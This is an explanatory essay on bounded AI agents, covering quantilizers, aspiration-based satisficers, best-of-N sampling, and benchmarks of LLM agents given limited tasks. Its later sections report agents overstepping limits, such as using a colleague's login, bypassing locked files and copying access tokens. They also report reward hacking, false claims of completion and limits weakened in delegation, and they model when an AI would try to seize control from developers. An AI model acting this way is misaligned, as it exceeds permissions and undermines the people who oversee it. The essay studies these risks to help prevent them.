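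The designer also has to find out the base distribution, D. A one-in-a-million event probably won't occur in 10,000 recorded examples, so a system that learns D from examples has to estimate the event's probability without having seen it. If the estimate is one in 1,000, the quantilizer may build a maximiser once in 100 jobs.

A designer can't avoid the difficulty by giving every possible plan the same probability, because Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would then apply to the quantilizer too. The quantilizer's protection comes from the base distribution, and random choice adds none by itself.

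### Asking again

Turner has pointed out that a quantilizer needs more than a base distribution that is safe to sample from, because people would probably rerun the agent until it produced something interesting. The interesting plans therefore have to be safe as a group, even if they make up a tiny part of the distribution.

Suppose that only one plan in 1,000 under D does the job, and that these plans, including the one that builds a maximiser, all rank at the top. With a *q* of 0.1, the agent produces a plan that does the job 1 per cent of the time, so a user who keeps asking needs about 100 attempts. The first plan that works has a one in 1,000 chance of building a maximiser, compared with one in 100,000 for a single attempt. The user has in effect lowered *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 without changing the program.

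A designer could limit the number of attempts, but the limit would have to cover everyone who can run the program. If a thousand people each run it once and they keep only the most impressive result, the effect is much the same as if one person had run it a thousand times.

### Tests in simple games

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey nevertheless built approximate quantilizers for three simulated tasks. In each task, the agent received a misleading score, and Carey separately measured what he wanted. He took recordings of people doing the task, kept the fraction *q* with the highest misleading scores, and trained a neural network to copy them. Each recording covered a whole episode, so the method quantilized sequences of moves rather than single moves.

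| Task | Score given to the agent | What Carey wanted | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car between two hills | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| A hopping robot | Forward lean | Keep going and cover ground | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

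The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks by the measure Carey cared about, but they did not consistently beat imitation of all the recordings, good and bad. With the robot, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of *q* made little difference. With the car and the pinball machine, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results do not fully support the statement in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

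Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Carey therefore expected quantilization to do best there, but it did best on the robot task. Two possible sources of error, he writes, are that the program had only a sample of human play, 380 recordings for pinball, and that the network only approximated those recordings. Any agent that learns its base distribution would have the same problems, but the limited sample is a bigger problem for a quantilizer because it discards most of its examples. With a *q* of 0.01, it would learn from only about four of the 380 recordings.

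### Sampling limits in language models

Best-of-N sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, is similar to quantilizing. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. An answer must be among the N attempts to be returned, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in one attempt. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1. Its answers rank slightly lower by score, at about the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for a random answer from the top tenth.

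*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, because the program increasingly picked answers that the scoring model scored too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. The guarantee in Carey's formula also rises and then falls as *q* shrinks, although the formula describes the worst case and the experiment measured actual accuracy.

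The fall isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses best-of-N and two variants, including Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of attempts random. As selection becomes stronger, the true quality of the answers can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Where it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold and proposes ways to tune the method to stop there, which is the same problem as choosing *q*.

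*From Curiosity to Caution* describes another method, called caution, which picks a winner after lowering the scores of answers unlike those the scoring model was trained on. A popular explanation for reward hacking is that the model scores such answers inaccurately and that a large N produces more of them. With caution, accuracy kept improving as N grew. A quantilizer doesn't adjust the scores of individual plans in this way. It ranks an unfamiliar plan by U alone and relies on the base distribution to make such plans rare.

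Neither paper tests a quantilizer, and the failures they study are bad answers rather than new agents. For school maths, researchers can find the hacking threshold by raising N until accuracy drops, then lowering it again. A designer can't safely do this with an agent that might build a maximiser, because the designer might learn that *q* was too small only after the agent had built one.

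## Does aiming at a target, not a minimum, keep an agent bounded?

A quantilizer still ranks a plan for more paperclips above a plan for fewer, and only its base distribution keeps it away from the top-ranked plans. A designer could instead define the goal so that making too many paperclips is as much a failure as making too few. Armstrong discussed this idea in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) and called such an agent a doubly bounded satisficer. This is the band satisficer from the earlier examples.

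### Two bounds

In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses between two numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Choosing at random gives an average of 1/2, and always taking the larger gives 2/3. A third rule takes the larger only when both numbers exceed 1/2, and otherwise chooses at random. Both exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the larger then averages 5/6, compared with 3/4 for a random choice. The rule's average is therefore

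1/2 + 1/4 × (5/6 − 3/4) = 25/48

or about 0.52. (An online copy of the post prints 19/48, which can't be right because it is lower than the average for choosing at random.)

Suppose the agent's band runs from 0.51 to 0.6. Choosing at random scores below the band, the third rule scores within it, and always taking the larger scores above it. A threshold satisficer with a target of 0.51 could become a maximiser of U here, but the band satisficer has to refuse because maximising would take it above 0.6.

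An agent that aims for a target range may still become a maximiser of a different utility function, one that equals 1 if U is in the range and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent wants an expected 8 to 11 paperclips. A successor that maximises its chance of landing in that range will almost certainly make about ten, so its expected number is acceptable. But like Bostrom's endless inspector, this successor can always recount its paperclips to become more certain that it has hit the target.

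This successor isn't always acceptable, because an agent that tries to get U into the band can still have an *expected* U outside it. In the game with two numbers, at least one number falls between 0.51 and 0.6 only about 17 per cent of the time. When neither does, both choices are equally good by the successor's goal. If it then chooses at random, its expected U is about 0.505, just below the band.

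The band also allows gambles. Suppose an agent has a 1/8 chance of always taking the larger number, and otherwise chooses at random. Its average is 25/48, the same as the third rule's. The upper bound therefore still allows the agent to become a maximiser of U with a small probability, though not with certainty.

### A target that moves

A narrow band can even give an agent a reason to become a maximiser. Suppose Sally, on the game show, accepts only an expected number between 8.9 and 9.1. If she wins the toss, she takes 9 because 10 is outside the band. If she loses, she gets 8, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would take 10 after a win, and so would expect 9 before the toss. That is inside the band, so Sally should rewrite herself as a maximiser.

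Her mistake is to apply the same band after the toss as before it. To average 9, she has to aim for 10 after winning. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project called SatisfIA that designs agents whose targets, called aspirations, change in this way. An aspiration can apply to any measurable quantity, such as a number of apples or the average temperature of the Earth, and more of that quantity need not be better.

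Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describe the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected total equal a single number. The agent first uses its model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still achieve from each situation, and after each action. These two numbers are the ends of a feasibility interval. At each decision, the agent then:

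1. gives every action its own aspiration, which is the value in that action's interval closest to the agent's current aspiration;
2. picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one, and one whose aspiration is no lower;
3. chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current aspiration;
4. sees what happens, and moves its aspiration to the same relative position in the new situation's interval as it had in the action's interval.

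Before the toss, Sally's interval runs from 8.5 to 9, so an aspiration of 9 is at the top. If she wins, the interval runs from 9 to 10 and her aspiration moves to the new top, 10, so she refuses the 9 without having to rewrite herself. If she had started with an aspiration of 8.75, halfway up the interval, her aspiration after winning would be 9.5, and she would toss another coin to choose between 9 and 10.

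Heitzig, Dima and Fischer use the example of a household robot that shops for apples, which the market sells in packs of three. The robot can buy one pack or two.

| Action | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport, which arrives in time two days out of three | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If it picks public transport and staying at home, it always takes public transport, because that action can average 2.5 by itself. When it reaches the market, its aspiration rises to 3.75 to make up for the days when it doesn't. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise.

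### What the algorithm guarantees

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the expected total equals the aspiration if the aspiration lies in the first feasibility interval and the world model predicts correctly. The proof works backwards from the last step. The probabilities in step 3 keep the average equal to the aspiration at each decision, and the rescaling in step 4 keeps it equal across the possible results. The proof also assumes that the model has finitely many situations and that the agent never returns to one it has left.

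In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. The user gives the agent an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of averages. For example, the set for a shopping trip might contain every combination of ten apples and oranges that costs at most one euro per fruit. The agent never adds the quantities up into a single score, so the set has to specify which trade-offs are acceptable.

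With several quantities, the region of achievable averages can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the result of one fixed reference policy, so *d* quantities require *d* + 1 of them. Dima and colleagues show that if any acceptable combination of averages is achievable, some choice of reference policies produces a shape that contains an acceptable combination.

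The method needs only modest computation for its kind. The computation needed for preparation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model. Each later decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, however many situations the model contains. If the aspiration set also has one of these simple shapes, the time grows no faster than *d*⁴.

Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they measured it in simulation. They generated random worlds with ten time steps, two actions at each step and two possible results of each action, which gives about a million possible endings. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities, *d*, from one to eight. On average, the search needed fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities. The experiments measured how much computation planning takes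 and didn't test whether the agents were safe.

The algorithm can also make a satisficer more moderate. Suppose an agent wants an expected total of at least 9, and a fair coin will decide whether it can achieve anything from 0 to 20 or only 0. The most it can expect is 10, so its aspiration is the range from 9 to 10. If the coin lands well, the algorithm raises this range to between 18.5 and 19.5. A threshold satisficer would accept 20, but this agent now treats 20 as too much. Dima and colleagues observe that an agent that starts as a satisficer can in this way come to avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

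### Learning instead of planning

All of this assumes that the agent already has a good model of the world. The project began with agents that learned by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) reports tests of several algorithms for such agents on repeated choices among slot machines and on two small grid worlds, one of them a boat race. The results were promising for the slot machines but fell short in the harder tasks.

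One reason is that aiming at a target requires more accurate estimates than maximising does. A maximiser needs to know only which action is best, but an agent aiming for a reward of exactly 10 has to know how much reward each action will bring. Early in training, the agents' estimates were too low, so only the highest-scoring actions seemed likely to reach the target. In the slot-machine task, the agent began each episode by maximising and overshot the target. It later learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end of the episode. An agent that underestimates its rewards can therefore act like a maximiser even though its target is moderate.

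Dumas and Heitzig also tried a simpler rule, which subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. This rule can miss the target even with perfect estimates. Suppose the target is 10, the first step brings either 5 or 15 with equal probability, and the agent can then collect up to 10 more. After 5 it collects another 5, but after 15 it can't give anything back, so it averages 12.5. Under rescaling, it would collect nothing more in either case and average 10, as intended. But subtraction was more stable in the experiments, because it depends less on exact estimates. In one version of the algorithm, rescaling caught up on the slot machines and the boat race when training lasted a million steps instead of 100,000.

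Heitzig then switched to planning, which worked much better. Dima and colleagues (slightly corrected version, February 2025) report that learned estimates look viable for a single quantity in preliminary experiments. In July 2024, Heitzig published two more models of the damage that misaligned optimisation might do.

### Four paperclips, or a small chance of a million

An agent can meet any feasible target on average with a lottery between two extreme outcomes. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer describe an agent that should return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature equal the target. They call this "catastrophic for safety" and designed their algorithm to prefer intermediate actions.

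The lottery problem returns when the agent can delegate. Suppose an agent aims for an expected total of 4 paperclips. It could order a box of ten with a probability of 40 per cent, or it could, with a probability of four in a million, release a maximiser that will make a million paperclips. Both plans have an expected total of 4, so the target alone doesn't rule out the second.

The algorithm's ordinary steps could produce this lottery. If the two candidates are doing nothing and releasing the maximiser, their aspirations are 0 and a million, and step 3 assigns the maximiser a probability of four in a million. If the lower candidate is instead bending some wire, which can produce exactly 4 paperclips, the maximiser's probability is zero. Safety therefore depends on how the agent picks its candidates, which the proof does not restrict.

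Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for this choice. One is low variance, which means the total usually falls close to its average. Another is closeness to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. A third is low disordering potential, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future, whether by choice or through a fault. The next table applies the criteria to four ways of getting an average of 4 paperclips.

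| Plan | Variance | Disordering potential afterwards | Distance from what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend four pieces of wire | 0 | Ordinary | Small |
| 40 per cent chance of ordering a box of ten | 24 | Ordinary | Small |
| Four-in-a-million chance of releasing a maximiser | About 4 million | Possibly very low if the maximiser is released | Large, if people rarely do this |
| Build a helper that maximises the chance of exactly four | Almost 0 | Possibly very low | Large, if people rarely do this |

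Accounting for variance works well for the lottery but not for the last plan, because variance falls as the helper's endless checking becomes more successful.

Keeping disordering potential low may even favour releasing a maximiser. If every action has a predictable result, the measure is the logarithm of the number of futures the agent could still bring about. An agent with three choices left, each among ten actions, can bring about 1,000 futures and scores about 6.9. If it releases a maximiser that takes over and follows a course the model can predict, only one future remains and the score is 0. Uncertainty about the maximiser's behaviour would raise the score, but the agent's loss of influence lowers it. Attainable utility has a similar weakness.

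Staying close to a default policy protects better. The agent draws candidate actions at random and is less likely to draw those that score badly. In the simplest setting, where closeness to the default policy is the only criterion and later steps are ignored, the chance of drawing an action is proportional to its probability under that policy. If people would release a maximiser once in a million times, doing so is a candidate in about one draw in a million. When it is a candidate and the alternative is doing nothing, the agent chooses it four times in a million, so it releases a maximiser about four times in a trillion overall. But this protection depends on a trusted distribution, as a quantilizer's does, and has the same weaknesses.

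None of these criteria is an absolute prohibition. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising them, because they want to avoid the unintended results of optimisation. Simple criteria can also have unwanted results. Suppose an agent must collect 14 apples in a week and can pick up to six a day. If it picks as few as it can each day while still being able to reach 14, it picks none for four days, two on the fifth, and the maximum of six on each of the last two.

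A designer could instead include a limit on the danger in the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues allow goals that limit the probability of an undesirable event, so one of the quantities could be 1 if the agent releases a maximiser and 0 otherwise, with its expected value limited to at most one in a billion. This would exclude the four-in-a-million lottery, provided the agent can use its model to recognise a maximiser. The designer would then have to define what counts as a maximiser, just as a ban on subagents requires a definition of a subagent.

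In *Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that an agent might "outsource" maximisation, and that a further rule against causing other agents to maximise is beyond their project's present scope. They also treat the agent as entirely separate from its environment, so the theory doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own program. The theory treats another agent that does part of the task as part of the environment, and the guarantee about the average holds whether or not that agent is mild.

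Rewriting this agent into a maximiser could be especially easy, because it already works out the policy that would maximise the total in order to find its feasibility intervals. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer mention that the intervals could come from two more moderate policies instead. The agent would then no longer need to compute the maximising policy, but the range of totals it could guarantee would be narrower.

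### Must every agent maximise something?

A common objection to this approach is that any coherent agent maximises something. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, which rule out such cycles, chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. On this view, an agent with an aspiration either can be exploited or is effectively a maximiser.

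Heitzig and his colleagues reply that what matters is how the agent chooses. Jacobs and colleagues define a maximiser as an agent whose program takes an objective function, searches for the action with the highest expected value, and outputs that action. Without this condition, they note, every agent would be a maximiser, because one can always invent a function afterwards that is highest for whatever the agent did. If a robot bends four pieces of wire, the function could be 1 for bending four pieces and 0 for everything else, but this doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do next.

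This answers the trivial version of the objection, but the theorem concerns utility functions over outcomes, which could be informative. An agent with an aspiration of 4 paperclips doesn't fit the theorem either. It accepts a coin toss between 0 and 8 paperclips but rejects a certain 0 and a certain 8. An expected utility maximiser values the toss at the average of the values of its two prizes, so it can't prefer the toss to both. No utility function that depends only on the number of paperclips therefore describes this agent.

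An aspiration-based agent can still avoid some forms of exploitation. Suppose a toss leaves an agent with either 0 or 8 paperclips, and a trader then offers to exchange the result for exactly 4, for a penny. An agent with a fixed target of 4 would pay in either case, although it had been content with the toss. The aspiration-based agent declines, because its aspiration has moved to match the result. This shows that an agent can resist a trader without maximising, but not that it is safe from every trade.

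*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that neither rationality nor practical success requires agents to act like expected utility maximisers. It recommends systems that are coherent only within a limited role, as a robot vacuum cleaner is, and suggests that people could build very capable systems by combining such tools. It also considers the possibility that some people will want to build advanced systems without these limits.

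The reply about definitions doesn't establish that an aspiration-based agent is safe, because harm depends on what the agent does, however it is programmed. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer note that when an action can't match the agent's current aspiration, the agent aims for one end of that action's interval. If it takes the action, it behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. The level of the target also matters, because an agent that can make at most a million paperclips and aspires to make a million has to follow the maximising policy at every step.

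## What do trained AI systems do with limited tasks?

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a language model has no utility function or target that a designer wrote down. Its developers train a neural network to produce text that scores well, and nobody can inspect the network to find a number that counts as "enough". *The behavioral selection model*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a trained system as if it contained motivations, each of which favours actions expected to lead to some result. One motivation might be to close every bracket in a piece of code. A system can have many such motivations without any coherent long-term goal, so there may be no definite answer to whether it would approve a maximiser as its successor.

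### Three places for a limit

People give trained AI systems limited tasks, such as finding ten suppliers. The limit can be in the prompt (the text the model reads before it acts), in the reward used to train the model, or in the software that runs it. The system's expected behaviour depends on where the limit is.

A limit in the prompt works only while the model keeps applying it. It should work best when it is explicit and recent, and it won't constrain a helper agent that never sees it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that prohibitions lose their effect in long conversations while requirements can keep theirs, and that repeating the prohibitions restores compliance. If the same is true of limits on quantity, a model told to find ten suppliers and then stop could still search for suppliers late in a long conversation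 but fail to stop at ten.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how often agents take actions nobody requested during harmless programming jobs. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate of such actions from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

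A limit in the training reward should teach the model a habit of stopping. For example, if the reward for finding suppliers stopped rising at ten and fell with every wasted step, the model would probably learn to stop at ten. A copy of the network would have the same habit, but a helper built on a different network might not. The habit also might not extend to tasks unlike those in training.

Software can enforce a limit regardless of how the model tends to behave. For example, a purchasing program could refuse any order after the tenth. This works as long as the model can't bypass the program, and it limits any helpers the model uses only if the program counts their orders too.

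### Keeping a quantity in range

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can avoid having too much of something. They put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through four text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model saw the rules, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

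| Task | What doing well requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a renewable resource | Taking a steady amount and leaving enough to regrow | Haiku took too much; GPT-4o mini took too little and often repeated a cycle |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Adding when it is low and waiting when it is high | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Doing the same for each | Both models sometimes drove one quantity far above its target |
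| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | Sharing up to ten units a step between them | Both models tended to put everything into one total |

The tasks with targets most closely resemble the band satisficer's task. Random changes lower each quantity by about one unit a step on average, so the model needs to add about one unit a step to compensate. Each unit it adds earns 1 point. There is no penalty while the quantity is within 10 of its target, but outside that range the model loses points equal to ten times the distance from the target at every step.

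In one run with two quantities, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for the first few steps and then began adding to the second even though it was already too high. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time. That earned 325 points, while the penalty for overshooting was more than 100,000. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

A maximiser of these rewards would have stopped adding long before. It also wouldn't have put all ten units into the first total at every step from the eleventh onwards, as Haiku did in one run. On the last step, this earned about 0.9 points, whereas putting the ten units into the neglected total would have earned about 6.3. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the models to runaway optimisers, which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. Armstrong's satisficer becomes a maximiser because it expects to reach its target that way, whereas these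 models abandoned a target they had been meeting.

The paper offers several hypotheses about the cause:

- The models may copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the current situation.
- They may fall back on a habit of treating more as better, which is the usual assumption in reinforcement learning.
- Their training may have added rewards together in a simple sum, which often makes it good enough to pursue one objective and neglect the rest.
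- Long repetition may shift the network's internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the copying explanation some support. It reports that language models are more likely to make mistakes when the text they are reading already contains mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. Copying would also explain why GPT-4o mini sometimes harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in an endless cycle. One way to test this would be to hide the history, since the model can do these tasks from the current state alone. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, copying would be the most likely cause.

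It is less clear how often the models fail. The paper gives no overall failure rates, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose searched the logs by hand for recurring patterns. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, says that models failed "frequently" with two targets, while *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up research, says that models "occasionally" flip into this behaviour. Some runs succeeded throughout. The February 2026 version of the paper still reports only two models, both from 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer ones behave this way.

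### Stopping short and going too far

Newer agents also make the opposite mistake of falling short of the target. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until a separate program had confirmed a set number of distinct, valid items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items from a code repository, but only three out of nine in each condition when the number was 100. The benchmark records duplicate submissions and false claims of completion. In a separate comparison, a controller that tracked progress for the agent eliminated duplicates and succeeded 69 to 78 per cent of the time.

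These agents may have stopped because they lost track of the work, so stopping early doesn't show that a system is satisficing. Systems also don't always stop when they have the information they need to decide. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop searching on the basis of their own judgements of the evidence. When the experimenters told Qwen3-8B, a small model, that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier but didn't consider what it had found. A threshold satisficer would stop when it judged that it had enough, which the agents in this study didn't reliably do.

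An agent can also pursue a modest goal by excessive means. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model play the user from there. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, which made 900 trials:

- The user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.
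- The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file, but the file is locked.

The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means the least overreach. About seven trials in ten scored 1. Results varied widely between situations, with the rate of the particular behaviour that Lim and Neo were looking for ranging from 1 to 94 per cent. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 per cent of trials.

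When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing file protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in some trials. How well a limit in the prompt works can therefore depend on the model. Lim and Neo also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Here the task was limited but the means of doing it were not, which is different from a satisficer building a maximiser.

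### What reaches the helper

In many current systems, one model divides up a task and directs helper models. A limit in the directing model's prompt reaches a helper only if the directing model passes it on. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models directed helpers to build AI agents for tasks such as compliance review. In 29 of 292 builds, the directing model had a required detail but didn't include it in any message to a helper. The strongest models tested, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never made this mistake.

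That is encouraging, but an omitted limit is harder to notice than an omitted requirement. If a helper isn't given the name of a data field, the program it writes will fail. But a helper that finds forty suppliers because it wasn't told to stop at ten has still found the ten the user wanted, so the user may not notice that the limit was left out.

Information can also be lost between a helper and the model directing it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a helper that couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the directing model kept sending it similar requests. A directing model might likewise order the same work again if it isn't told that a helper has finished.

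Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, came closer to measuring whether limits survive. In their experiments, one model reviewed a request and correctly found a reason not to proceed, such as a missing security approval. A second model then received a handoff note and chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the note stated the restriction directly, the second model never took the forbidden action. The results were very different when the note was rewritten in other ways.

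| How the note treated the restriction | Notes in which it lost its force | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the matter to whoever was responsible | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it through several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Weakened notes often still mentioned the missing approval, but described it as a formality. In another test, Sun and colleagues restored the full description of the restriction in 64 notes, most of which had been weakened, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero.

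The experimenters chose how to rewrite the notes, so these figures don't measure how often a model would weaken a limit by itself. But they show that a helper can obey a limit when it receives one and ignore it after a bad summary. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this weakening "constraint drift" and proposes attaching signed limits to every delegated task. Trained refusals don't reliably survive delegation either. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that delegation made harmful compliance much more common for some models and less common for others.

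Limits built into the software depend less on what the models write. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three programming agents and found that, in all 45 runs, a helper could write files outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that in OpenCode, another programming agent, helpers inherit the parent's prohibitions but not its permissions, and by default can't start helpers of their own. A helper that stays within these limits can still do far more of the task than anyone needs.

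Software can also fail to stop work that is no longer needed. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. The enchanted broomstick's helpers also carried on after the deadline, but in Claude Code the cause was a faulty stop command, not the agent's goal.

No published experiment appears to test whether a model with a "good enough" target gives its helpers the same target or prefers a helper without one. Armstrong's and Tyler's arguments about delegation therefore remain untested in these systems. A simple test would be to ask a model to obtain nine items through three helpers and record what it tells them. If it tells each helper to get at least nine, it will end up with 27 or more. The experimenters could then offer the model a choice between a helper that stops at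 the target and a more capable one that doesn't.

### How training might produce open-ended goals

A system that usually stops today might not stop if trained differently. In a LessWrong question, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, Young (2026) suggests three ways this could happen. Developers might train a model on tasks that have no natural end. They might reward it for a total that can always grow, as happened with a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. Or training on limited tasks might produce a network that pursues an open-ended goal internally but still does well on those tasks. Young thinks the last is very unlikely, because the goal would have to persist beyond the training episode, outperform simpler habits and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

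Young doesn't expect endless checking to be a cause, arguing that "current models are satisficers" and don't seem to reason about reducing uncertainty. One reader replied that current models stop mainly because they handle long tasks badly, and that more capable models with the same values would maximise. *Push Your Agent* gives this reply some support, since its agents often stopped before they had collected enough. But it doesn't show that a more capable agent would continue past the target. To test that, an experimenter would have to give an agent reliable progress tracking and see whether it stops at 100 items when it could easily collect more.

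Young also argues that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal, such as acquiring computers, once it has achieved its main goal. This is true if the agent is sure it has finished. The reader objected that many training goals, such as being helpful, have no clear finishing point. Young answered that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine".

Another reader gave a more ordinary reason to expect open-ended behaviour, which is that people will ask for it. Someone will tell a capable system to make the world much better, and the system can follow this instruction only if it can act on an open-ended goal. This is probably the most straightforward route to open-ended behaviour, because it doesn't require training to go wrong, but it is less informative about a system given a limited task.

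The same reader also thinks a capable mind would naturally care about things beyond its training. For example, people who discovered they were living in a simulation would care whether someone switched off the computer running it, although evolution never prepared them for that. The reader adds that a mind is rarely indifferent between two options, since some consideration usually favours one. If that is true of language models, they differ from the threshold satisficer, which treats all acceptable plans alike. Training would have given them preferences among those plans, and whether they chose a maximiser would depend on those preferences.

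### Satisfying the wants an AI already has

If training leaves a system with unintended wants, developers might satisfy those that take little to fulfil. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score on each task. Developers could easily provide the score, so withholding it would give the AI an unnecessary reason to cheat. The essay compares such a want to hunger, which can lead decent people to steal but causes little trouble when they have enough to eat.

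Under the proposal, developers should pay the AI only while they haven't caught it undermining their control, and only if payment doesn't make it much less useful or substantially risk making its unintended goals more ambitious. To set the payment, they would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, for example a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral result such as no payment. The right guaranteed payment makes the AI roughly indifferent between the two.

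Suppose the best inexpensive outcome is worth 1 to the AI and the neutral result is worth 0. The guaranteed payment is then worth 0.99. If the AI puts the probability that developers will keep their promise at *c*, and the probability that it could successfully seize control at *p*, it has a reason to try only when

p > 0.99 × c

The AI would need to be more than 89.1 per cent sure of success with 90 per cent trust, and more than 49.5 per cent sure with 50 per cent trust. An agent near a ceiling, like the capped maximiser that left the power station alone, has little to gain from a gamble.

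The calculation assumes that seizing control offers the AI nothing better than developers can offer. If the AI also has an ambitious goal that makes success worth 10, then at 90 per cent trust it needs only about a 9 per cent chance of success for seizing control to be the better option. The essay accepts that satisfying such an AI's small wants could make matters worse by leaving it freer to pursue the ambitious goal. Relying on payment would also be risky if the AI overestimated its chances or became powerful enough to be nearly certain of success.

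Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. The essay reports two informal trials with Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and rejected both options in the other. One trial also had a design error that made the guaranteed option at least as good as the gamble, so choosing it would have revealed very little.

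An AI that is sure of its score might also work less hard. If the desire for a high score is what keeps it trying after its code has failed a test ten times, it may give up sooner once that score is guaranteed. On the other hand, it might do better work on tasks that people can't easily check, because it would have less reason to make poor work look good. The essay suggests that developers measure the effect and correct any loss with a little more training, but it warns that an AI that learns to try very hard may no longer be content with the score it is given.
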